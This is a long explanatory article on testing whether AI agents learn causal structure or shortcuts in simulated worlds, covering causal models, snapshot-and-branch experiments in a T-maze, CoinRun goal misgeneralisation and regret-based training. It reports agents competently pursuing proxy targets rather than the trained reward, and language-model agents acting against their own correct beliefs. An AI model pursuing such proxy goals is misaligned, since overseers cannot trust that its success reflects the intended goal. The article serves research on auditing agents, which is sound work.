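# Testing in simulated worlds whether AI agents have learned causes or shortcuts

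## Causal knowledge, shortcuts and what a simulator lets an experimenter do

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Some agents learn by trial and error in one environment, while others are language models that read a description of their situation and write their next move. Researchers usually judge an agent by how often it succeeds, but it can succeed either because it has learned what causes what in its environment or because it relies on a pattern that happened to hold while it was learning. Experimenters can use simulated worlds (grids, video games, physics puzzles, invented organisms) to find out which, because they can read the world's rules and change one thing at a time.

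A small invented world shows the problem. An agent stands in a corridor, too far from the door at the end to see whether it is open. A lever and a lamp are beside the agent. At the start of each round, a hidden timer has an even chance of firing. When it fires, it pulls the lever down and lights the lamp at the same moment. The lever opens the door, but the lamp has no effect. One time in ten, the door jams and stays shut even with the lever down. The agent can walk or wait. It earns one point for walking through an open door, loses one point for walking into a shut door, and earns nothing for waiting.

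The points are the *reward*, the number the environment uses to score what the agent does. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, over many attempts, to collect more reward. It does this by adjusting the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns what the agent has observed into actions. A *rollout* is one run of an agent in an environment, in this case one round.

Suppose training leaves one agent with the policy "walk when the lamp is lit" and another with the policy "walk when the lever is down". In the half of the rounds in which the timer fires, both walk and average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. In the other half both wait, so each averages 0.4 points a round overall. Because the two always make the same move, more rounds like these would not tell them apart. Now the experimenter disconnects the timer and sets the lever and the lamp by separate coin tosses. The agent that follows the lever still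 averages 0.4. The agent that follows the lamp walks whenever the lamp is lit, and in half of those rounds the lever is up and the door is shut. Its average drops to 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1) = −0.05, slightly worse than never moving.

### Shortcuts

The lamp policy is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works in training because of an incidental regularity and fails when that regularity breaks. The usage goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many seemingly unrelated failures of machine learning were examples of this problem. In a toy example much like the corridor, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could sort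 these pictures correctly, using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network used position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the layout changed.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in a test. Geirhos and colleagues point out that without one, no test score can show which of the three rules a network has learned. Randomising the size of the stars and moons exposes a network that counts pixels, but a network that goes by position would still score well. A good score under altered conditions therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the alteration breaks.

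The word "shortcut" is somewhat loose, because it presupposes a rule that somebody intended. If nobody will ever run the corridor without its timer, the lamp is a good guide. Shortcuts can fail when conditions change, and an agent's own actions often change those conditions.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a realistic counterpart of the lamp. A network learns to drive by copying a human, and its camera image includes a dashboard indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which is nearly always right on recordings of the human. When the network itself drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. An identical network that sees the same image with the dashboard masked out drives well.

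An agent may have learned a shortcut if extra information improves its test score but worsens its behaviour. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two networks, only one of which had access to the car's past positions. The network with this history was better at predicting driving demonstrations that neither network had trained on (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse in the game, scoring 145 on distance driven against the other network's 269 and having 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

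Larger models still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists current examples: driving policies that see the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of those fixes transfers to another case. The paper also notes that some researchers attribute these failures to feedback, in which an agent's own small errors carry it into unfamiliar situations, rather than to confusion about causes. For robots that follow spoken or written commands, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) stresses that the policy picks up the correlation because it is simpler to learn than the task.

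### The corridor as a causal model

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, saying how each variable is produced by its causes and by chance. For the corridor, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

- Timer = 1 with probability 0.5
- Jam = 1 with probability 0.1
- Lever = Timer
- Lamp = Timer
- Door = Lever × (1 − Jam)

The matching *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects: Timer to Lever, Timer to Lamp, Lever to Door, and Jam to Door. The timer is a *confounder* of the lamp and the door, a common cause that makes them vary together although neither affects the other.

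An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. For example, do(Lamp = 1) replaces the equation "Lamp = Timer" with "Lamp = 1". The other equations stay the same, so the timer still controls the lever. An intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), forcing the flame to low makes the meat come out rare but leaves the gas knob at high. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example closer to the lamp, the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The gauge's reading is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and setting it to zero does not change that pressure.

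A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in the same episode, chance events included, had one thing been different. That gives three kinds of query about the corridor, and the lamp gets a different answer under each:

- Association: the lamp is lit; how likely is the door to be open? P(Door = 1 | Lamp = 1) = 0.9.
- Intervention: somebody switches the lamp on by hand; how likely is the door to be open? P(Door = 1 | do(Lamp = 1)) = 0.45, the same as if nobody had touched anything. For the lever, P(Door = 1 | do(Lever = 1)) = 0.9.
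- Counterfactual: the lamp was lit and the door was open; would the door have been open had the lamp been dark? P(Door_{Lamp = 0} = 1 | Lamp = 1, Door = 1) = 1. The subscript marks the imagined change.

The counterfactual gives a different probability from the intervention, although the two may seem to differ only in tense. If the lamp is switched off in a future round, do(Lamp = 0), the door is open with probability 0.45. If it had been off in the round that has already happened, the door would certainly still have been open. Kaddour and colleagues describe the standard three-step procedure for working this out. Abduction infers the chance events from what happened. Because the lamp was lit and the door was open, the timer must have fired and the door must not have jammed. Action changes only the lamp's equation, to Lamp = 0. Prediction recomputes everything else with the same chance events,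 and the door is still open.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three kinds of query as a hierarchy. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argues that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one, however much data there is from lower levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses this hierarchy and calls its levels seeing, doing and imagining. The corridor illustrates Pearl's argument. A rival model in which the lamp opens the door, Door = Lamp × (1 − Jam), predicts the same record of untouched rounds as the true model, but it is wrong about what happens when somebody flips either switch.

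Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reinforcement learning agent can sometimes estimate the effect of its own actions directly, because those actions are interventions. This helps only with things the actions can affect. The agent in the corridor can only walk or wait, so it can never make the lamp and the lever vary independently. An agent that learns by copying recordings of someone else is at a greater disadvantage, because it runs no experiments during training.

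### What drives an agent and what it knows

Asking whether an agent has learned the causes can mean asking which features of the world drive its behaviour or asking what it knows about how the world works. Researchers often conflate the two. The second concerns *causal knowledge*, which means knowing how a world's variables affect one another well enough to predict what happens when one of them is changed from outside. An agent can pass a test of either and fail a test of the other.

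The coin-toss test shows that the lever drives the agent that walks when the lever is down. That is the right answer, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned that levers open doors. Its policy treats the lever as a sign, as the other agent's policy treats the lamp, and the lever happens to be the cause as well. To find out more, an experimenter can give the agent an arm, switch the timer off and leave the lever up. An agent that knows how the corridor works will pull the lever and then walk. An agent that has learned only "lever down, walk" may never move.

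Psychologists who study animals faced this difficulty long ago. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, review experiments with a transparent tube that has a trap in its floor. The animal must use a stick to push food out of the tube without pushing it into the trap. The few capuchin monkeys that succeeded needed long trial and error, and they kept making the same kinds of mistake. When the layout changed, some chimpanzees chose the correct end almost at once. This is harder to explain by a memorised habit, though other researchers dispute that reading.

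Another experiment in the review is closer to the corridor example. Rats learned that a light came before both a noise and food. When they later pressed a lever that made the noise, they searched for food less eagerly than when the noise came on its own, as if they took their press, not the light, to be the cause of the noise. According to Torresan and Baltieri, this fits the claim that rats distinguish what they observe from what they bring about, but it leaves open whether a rat would ever intervene on purpose to get the food.

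Language-model agents have the opposite problem, because they can describe a world correctly and then act against that description. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average payoffs, a task in which trying less familiar buttons helps. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning they picked the best button among those they had already tried. Further training by reinforcement learning narrowed this gap between reasoning and action. The models are small by 2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

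The pattern also appears in a newer model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through 200 rollouts in a nine-by-nine grid, where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They separately asked the model about the same situations, including whether it held the key, where the walls were and what each move would lead to. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. They also tracked which move the model favoured while it was reasoning, and found 161 switches from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six of its answers about the current state stayed correct.

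Three blocked moves are too few to estimate a rate, and because the questions were asked in separate runs, the model may not have had the answer available when it chose its move. Still, the result shows that a correct answer about the world does not establish that the answer guides what the agent does. Okcu and colleagues make the same point about a model's internal activity. They could use that activity to predict how settled the choice was, but targeted edits to it hardly ever steered the choice to the intended move.

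### What a simulator adds

Ordinary testing means running the agent many times and counting successes. In a simulator, the experimenter also has access to the true rules and can therefore judge whether an agent's account of the world is correct, not just plausible. The experimenter can also control chance and change a single variable, including in ways the world would never produce by itself, such as a lit lamp over a raised lever.

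Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from DeepMind, spell out how that control works; their best-known example is a T-shaped maze. They write the agent and its environment together as four functions:

- world state: w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω)
- observation: o_t = O(w_t, ω)
- the agent's memory: m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω)
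- action: a_t = A(m_t, ω)

The subscript t counts time steps. The symbol ω is the *random seed*, the number that fixes a simulator's chance events. Fixing ω leaves nothing to chance, so the same seed always gives the same rollout. This amounts to a structural causal model of the whole run, including the agent. A different seed gives a new rollout. Keeping the seed but changing the state at step t gives a second rollout that matches the original before t and departs from it at t.

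In practice, experimenters do this by *snapshot and branch*. They save the simulator's full state, then start several continuations from it that differ in one chosen respect. In the corridor, the experimenter saves the state just after the timer has fired, then runs one branch with the lamp lit and one with the lamp dark, keeping everything else the same. If the agent walks in one branch and waits in the other, the experimenter can conclude, without averaging over runs, that the lamp made the difference in that round.

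An experimenter can run this counterfactual in a simulator. Pearl observes that nobody can take patients who have had a drug and see how the same patients would have fared without it. Medical trials therefore have to compare groups. In the corridor, if the lever was up, the equations alone give a probability of 0.9 that the door would have opened had it been down, because a jam leaves no trace while the lever is up. The experimenter can find out whether it would have opened by rerunning the episode using the same seed, with the lever down.

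When a realistic simulator does not exist, or its owner restricts access, the analyst has to infer what an agent would do instead of testing it. Déletang and colleagues watched an unknown agent take a red reward in a room behind one gate, and asked which reward it would have taken if the other gate had been open. Their model gave a probability of 0.992 that it would again have taken the red one, but this assumed that the agent came from a known population, half of it trained to seek red and half to seek green. They say the question has no meaningful answer without such a reference group.

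This method can go wrong in three ways. A snapshot must include the agent's memory as well as the world, or the branches will start from different states. The seed must also cover the agent's own randomness, which matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same chance events in both branches, because many programs draw random numbers from a single sequence. If switching the lamp on uses an extra number, for example to make it flicker, then whether the door jams depends on a different number in that branch. The branches then differ in the door's random number as well as the lamp, though the experimenter meant to change only the lamp.

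Mistakes can also be hard to interpret. Neither agent saw a lit lamp over a raised lever in training, so an agent might make mistakes there just because the situation is unfamiliar. The direction of the mistakes helps distinguish this from reliance on the lamp. An agent that follows the lamp in both kinds of mismatch, lit with the lever up and dark with the lever down, is using the lamp, while erratic behavior in both shows only that the situation is new to the agent.

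### Three senses of reversibility

Talk of running a simulated world backwards covers three separate abilities.

The experimenter can rewind the simulator by restoring a saved state or by replaying the run from its seed up to an earlier step. This works even when events in the simulated world are irreversible.

The agent can undo opening the door if pushing the lever back up shuts it again. If the door latches open, only the experimenter can restore the corridor to its earlier state, by rewinding the simulation.

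A simulated world's rules can be run backwards only if each complete state could have come from just one earlier state. A corridor where the door latches open and the lever springs back fails this condition once the door is open, because the open door and raised lever look the same whether the lever moved a moment ago or an hour ago.

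## The T-maze: does the agent follow the reward or the floor?

Déletang and colleagues used a rewindable simulator to test which of two cues an agent follows in a small T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot of the stem, a reward pill lies at the end of one arm, and the floor is either grass or sand. Two neural networks of the same design learned to collect the pill by reinforcement learning. In agent A's training, each type of floor always appeared with the pill in the same arm, so A could succeed either by heading for the pill or by using the floor to choose an arm. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and arm, so the floor could not help it find the pill.

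Ordinary testing does not distinguish agents A and B, because each reached the pill with a probability of about 0.99 in mazes like the ones it trained on. But when the experimenters placed the pill in the left arm regardless of the floor, B went left with probability 0.996 and A with probability 0.536.

### Editing a run

The code for these experiments is public as Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*. It saves points in a run, each containing the state of the maze, the agent's memory, random seed and last move, and the picture of the maze it is about to receive. Experimenters can run different continuations from the same saved point, while the network's learned weights stay the same throughout. Later systems also save and branch runs to restart agents partway through a task.

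The agent samples its moves from probabilities that its network computes, so it needs a random seed separate from the maze's. After each edit the program redraws the maze, because otherwise the agent would still see the pill in its old place. When moving the pill, the experimenter must also move the invisible marker under it that ends the episode. The notebook that reproduces the results prepares 100 starting points with different seeds, then applies every alteration to the same 100.

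### Why agent A scores about one half

A could score 0.536 by always following the floor, since about half the floors point left. It could also score well below 0.99 by turning at random whenever it met an unfamiliar combination of floor and pill. Changing the floor and leaving the pill alone distinguishes these explanations. A then took the arm that went with the new floor in its training about 99% of the time, while B did so about half the time. The new floor contradicted the pill in roughly half of these mazes, so if A had turned at random in those, it would have followed the floor only about 75% of the time overall.

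The *adjustment formula*, a standard result in causal inference, explains how A can score 0.99 in one test and about one half in the other. It expresses the effect of an intervention in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities. In A's mazes a coin toss chooses between a grass world and a sand world, and this choice fixes both the floor and the pill's position. The kind of world is therefore a confounder of the two. Write T for the arm the agent takes, R for the arm with the pill, and F for the arm that the floor indicated in A's training. The derivation has three steps:

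1. Split the probability by floor: P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | do(R = left), F = f) × P(F = f | do(R = left)).
2. Moving the pill does not change the floor, so P(F = f | do(R = left)) is simply P(F = f).
3. Once the floor is fixed, no common cause is left that could link the pill's position to the agent's turn. The agent responds to a pill on the left in the same way whoever put it there, so P(T = left | do(R = left), F = f) equals P(T = left | R = left, F = f).

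Together these give:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | R = left, F = f) × P(F = f)

The probability for an untouched maze, P(T = left | R = left), is the same sum with P(F = f | R = left) in place of P(F = f). It weights each floor by how often that floor appears when the pill is on the left, whereas the probability under intervention weights each floor by how often it appears overall.

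Suppose, in round numbers, that A goes the floor's way 99% of the time regardless of the pill:

- Watching A: a left-hand pill always comes with a left-pointing floor, so the result is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.
- Moving the pill for A: each floor occurs half the time, so the result is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.50.
- Moving the pill for B, which goes to the pill on either floor: 0.996 × 0.5 + 0.996 × 0.5 = 0.996.

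The published 0.536 is slightly above 0.50. We would get that figure if the floor pointed left in 53.7% of the sampled mazes, since 0.99 × 0.537 + 0.01 × 0.463 = 0.536. Chance alone often produces an imbalance that large in a sample of 100 mazes.

The formula explains the result, but it could not have replaced the experiment. A left-hand pill over a right-pointing floor never occurs in A's own mazes, so the 0.01 could be found only by creating that combination, not by watching A for longer.

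Déletang and colleagues argue that observation alone cannot answer such questions. This is true of A in the mazes it trained on, where the notebook also tests it. In B's mazes, observation would be enough, because the pill and the floor vary independently and anyone watching would soon see A walk away from the pill half the time. The designer of those mazes has in effect already intervened, as a medical trial does by assigning treatments at random. A test set can therefore replace an edited run, provided it varies the right features enough.

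The floor labels in the published table look swapped. The description of A's training pairs sand with the left arm and grass with the right, but in the table A goes left on grass. The released code suggests why. It pairs sand with the upper arm of the maze as drawn on the screen, which the notebook labels "right". But the agent starts at the left of the screen and walks along the stem, so the upper arm is on its left. The mismatch affects only the names, not the result.

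A's failure is worse than the probability suggests. In the released code, A can see the whole maze, including the pill, throughout the episode, and reaching the empty end of an arm does not end the episode. After the five moves needed to get there, A has nine left, and the pill is four moves away. If the published run used the same settings, a score near one half means that A seldom turned back for the pill.

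These results concern what drives A's behaviour, not whether its network represents the pill's position. The network might compute that position accurately but not use it to choose a turn. B's success is inconclusive in the same way as the lever-following agent's success in the corridor, because the rule "move towards the pill" would also produce it. To test whether an agent has learned more than this rule, an experimenter would have to change the consequences, for example by making the pill subtract a point, and see whether an agent that could observe the change behaved differently.

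### Pushing the agent to the opposite wall

The experimenter can also intervene on the agent's own moves. Déletang and colleagues did this to find out how an agent carries information from the start of a maze to the end.

In this version the agent sees only the three-by-three square of tiles around it. A tile of grass or sand behind the starting point indicates which arm holds the pill, but the tile drops out of view when the agent takes one step forward. The agent then walks down a corridor three tiles wide and has to turn into the correct arm at the end. Agent A has a built-in memory that carries information from one step to the next. Agent B has none, so its choice at each step depends only on what it can see then. Both agents still find the pill nearly every time.

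B does this by using its position as a memory. While the cue is still visible, it moves to the wall on the side where the pill lies. From then on, it can see a wall on that side and open floor on the other, which is enough information to choose the correct turn.

To test this, the experimenters forced each agent to take two sideways steps, from one wall to the opposite one, and then let it continue on its own. They overrode only the agent's choice of move during these steps, while its memory kept updating as usual. Agent A still reached the correct arm with probability 0.996, whichever way it was pushed. Agent B did so with probability 0.107 after a push one way and 0.004 after a push the other.

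B scored far below 0.5, which is about what it would have scored if the push had only disoriented it and left it guessing. It reliably took the wrong arm, the one on the side it had been pushed to, so its position must have determined the turn.

The design of the networks already ruled out internal memory for B. The test is more informative about A, because an agent with a memory could still have learned to rely on the wall. A's result shows that it did not need the wall, but not what its memory holds. A might have stored the type of floor, or it might have decided at the first step to turn left and stored only that decision. The push came after the cue had disappeared, so the result is consistent with both. An experimenter could try to distinguish them by changing which floor goes with which arm late in the run, but only an agent able to learn of the change could respond to it.

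### An average that hides a failure

A high success rate can also hide situations in which an agent hardly ever succeeds. In another experiment, the agent has to pick up a pill in a square room. One agent trained with itself and the pill in random places in the room. The other always started in one corner region, with the pill in the region diagonally opposite. Each succeeded almost every time under its own training conditions.

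Déletang and colleagues then moved the pill into each quarter of the room in turn. The agent with the varied training coped with every quarter, but the other agent's success fell to 0.230 when the pill was in the northern quarter.

In the released code, that agent starts in the quarter called north, at most four steps from the pill. The notebook allows fourteen steps, so distance can't explain the failure. The agent had plausibly learned to cross the room and look for the pill only on the far side, though the success rates alone don't establish the exact rule. The platform game CoinRun poses the same problem on a larger scale, with a goal that stays in one place throughout training.

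The average is misleading even though it correctly describes the situations the agent met in training. None of those situations had the pill in the quarter where the agent started, so succeeding nearly always in training doesn't show that the agent can fetch a pill in general. The success of the agent with the varied training is better evidence of that ability, but only for changes in the pill's position, because the experiment did not change the size of the room or put walls in the way.

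### Telling a leader from a follower

Two agents, one red and one blue, each step left or right in a corridor. One leads, choosing at random, and the other copies it with occasional errors. The question is which agent is the leader.

In the released simulation, the follower copies the leader 90% of the time and otherwise goes left or right with equal probability. Half of those random choices match the leader, so the two differ 5% of the time. Whether red or blue leads, the chance that both go left is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the chance that red goes left and blue goes right is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Each combination has the same probability whichever one leads, so a record of a million rounds would not shift the odds on who leads from even.

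Forcing one agent to move changes this. Suppose the experimenter forces red to go right, and blue goes left. Blue would do that half the time if it were leading, but only 5% of the time if it were following red. Starting from even odds, the probability that blue leads is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If blue goes right instead, the probability that it leads falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 0.34. A single match is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates if the same agent leads in every round. After blue matches five forced moves, the probability that it leads falls to about 0.04.

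This case is harder for an observer than the grass-sand maze, where a more varied set of mazes would have exposed agent A without anyone editing a run. Here the two agents' moves are the only data, and more of the same data cannot help. In many real settings, timing could give the observer a clue because followers usually move later, but the simulation doesn't record timing.

### Choosing what to change

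The grass-sand experiment worked because the experimenters had created the link between floor and pill themselves, so they knew which variable to change. An analyst who receives a trained agent from somebody else may not know this. If A had relied on some other incidental regularity in the maze, changing the floor would not have revealed it, and the analyst might have concluded that A was sound.

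Small grid worlds make it look easier to find an unknown shortcut than it is. The maze has only a few features that could matter, so an analyst could try all of them. But features can also matter in combination, for example if an agent follows the floor only when the pill is on the left. Twenty features with two values each give more than a million combinations. The experiments show that the reasoning is valid and that the tools work, but not that an analyst could find an unknown shortcut in a complicated world.

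Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, automate the search by training an agent to look for situations where a causal model of its world makes wrong predictions. Their grid world contains food, keys, chests and a lamp with a button. The agent's health falls at every step, and only food restores it. Keys open chests, which give reward. The button switches the lamp and has no other effect.

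In two of the three layouts, the agent usually picks up a key before it reaches the food. A program that learns from records of these runs tends to infer that having a key improves health. The food itself predicts better health less reliably, because the experimenters added noise that sometimes shows food where there is none. The mistake is exposed only when the agent uses up its key on a chest and then eats without one.

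Volodin and colleagues also give a stripped-down example that shows why ordinary data favour the wrong conclusion. A program predicts a reward from two features. The sound feature is correct in every situation except for random errors, which occur with probability p. The spurious feature is always correct in the common situation and always wrong in a rare one, which the agent reaches with probability q. The best-fitting linear predictor gives the sound feature a weight of

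w = q / (p + q − pq)

and the spurious feature a weight of 1 − (1 − p)w. Take errors in 10% of cases. If the agent reaches the rare situation once in a thousand episodes, the sound feature gets a weight of about 0.01 and the spurious one about 0.99. If it reaches that situation half the time, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.18. Collecting more episodes of the same kind leaves q unchanged, and with it the preference for the spurious feature. The agent has to behave differently.

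For this reason they define the correct causal graph by its worst case. It is the graph whose prediction errors stay smallest even when the agent behaves in whatever way is most damaging to it:

G* = argmin_G max_π L_π(G)

Here G is a candidate graph, π is a policy, and L_π(G) is G's average prediction error on runs that follow π. The method approximates this by repeatedly fitting a model to the runs collected so far, rewarding the agent for exposing the model's weaknesses, and adding the resulting runs to the data.

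They compared three ways of setting the reward. The "edge" method picks one arrow in the current graph, such as the one from keys to health, and rewards the agent for making the supposed cause high while the supposed effect is low. The "node" method picks one variable and rewards the agent for bringing it to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much the same. The "loss" method rewards the agent whenever the model's predictions are wrong.

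In the layout with randomly placed objects, agents needed no special reward because random behaviour already broke the link between keys and food. In the other two layouts, agents that acted at random or pursued the ordinary reward hardly ever produced data that led to the right graph. Agents with an intervention reward produced such data more often. The loss method did best on the fixed map where the team compared all three methods. The edge and node methods learned quickly once they had picked the right target, but they had to guess it, as a human analyst would, and they stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew. The loss method largely avoids this guessing.

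This is only a partial answer for someone auditing an agent. Volodin and colleagues wrote the list of features by hand, including the combination "food present and key held", so the program never had to work out which variables were relevant. A feature missing from the list cannot appear in the graph. Their agent can create only situations that the rules of the world allow, whereas the experimenters in the T-maze could put any pill on any floor. Rewarding prediction errors also encourages the agent to seek out pure noise, which even a better model could not predict.

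Volodin and colleagues want a correct causal model of the world, while the T-maze experiments test what causes an agent's behaviour. In principle, Volodin and colleagues' search could also be used to study an agent. A program would predict A's turns from the position of the pill, and a second agent would earn reward for building mazes in which the prediction fails. The second agent should soon build a maze with the pill in one arm and a floor that indicates the other. Neither paper tries this, and somebody would still have to decide which parts of the maze the second agent could change.

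## CoinRun and tool-using language models: cues planted in training, then separated from the goal

The easiest shortcut to test for is one the experimenter planted. The experimenter picks an irrelevant cue, makes it accompany the goal throughout training, then separates the two and observes which one the agent follows. The grass-sand maze used this method, which also suits environments with too many features to test one by one.

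### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply is practically unlimited. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. An agent can therefore succeed either by seeking the coin or by heading right. The coin's fixed position was already part of the game, so nobody had to plant this cue.

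Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin in its usual place and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training on many different levels did not prevent this, because the levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate how an AI model can draw the wrong lesson from its training data.

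The success rate can hide this failure because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the visible coin more often than that, so the coin may have influenced its behavior somewhat.

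The agent might have learned to run to the wall at the end of the level rather than to head right, since both rules fit its behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

The training method also produces a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The two networks learned from the same rewards but picked up different shortcuts, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer.

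### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in a changed environment. They call it a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck, for example by falling into the first pit, and *goal misgeneralisation* when it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. An agent that runs skilfully past the coin has evidently learned something about how enemies and obstacles behave, but not what produces the reward. It can also do more harm than a clumsy agent, because it can bring about bad outcomes that require skill.

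To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run τ:

- The agent is pursuing a goal: p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)
- The agent is following a rule without a goal: p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here R is a possible goal, d is a possible rule, and η is the probability the analyst assigns to each in advance. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and its runs are, on average, more probable under the goal explanation than under the rule explanation.

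They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world where a goal is a square to reach. One agent walked to the place where the goal had been during training. Its run had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the explanation without a goal, so it was about eight million times more probable under the goal explanation. Another agent had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The figures for its run were 72 and 69, which favour the explanation without a goal. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun they judged competence by how well the agent got through the levels.

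Agents in other games made similar errors. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one helped the agent earn more reward. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

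Language-model agents can have such habits without anyone planting them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent solved every grid world in which it needed a key to open a door. But useless objects that looked like goals also influenced its moves. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

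### How much contrary training is enough

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) instead spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. The mouse's reliance on location was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged it, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

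*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can lose reward there by pursuing the cue. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the cue loses at most α on average. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a hundred, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training seldom finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. The theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, training could end with the cue-following policy, but it doesn't show that it will.

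Their remedy uses *regret*, the gap between the reward that a policy π earns in a level θ and the most that any policy could earn there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the average reward. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses levels to make regret large. If a mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere, even if such mazes are rare in the original mix.

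Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including those it meets after training. The proof assumes that the reward is correct even in the rare levels. An adversary that looked for low rewards might choose unsolvable mazes, where the agent would learn nothing. Regret in those mazes is zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret gains nothing by choosing them.

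They then tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on earlier experiments. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents kept following the cue until the share of levels that separated the cue from the goal reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. Regret-based training usually needed fewer of these levels. Its strongest version worked in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

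That version relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level, and such programs are rarely available outside simple worlds. A more practical method uses the best score the agent has achieved in that level so far. In the team's own version of Keys and Chests, one adversary using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. High scores are hard to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the method underestimates how much reward the agent is missing. An adversary also can't replay distinguishing levels if the generator never produces any, so it must be able to create them by editing other levels.

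### Predicting which cue an agent will follow

When several rules fit an agent's training, its choice among them can still follow a pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents on a second target. After training, they presented each agent with 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

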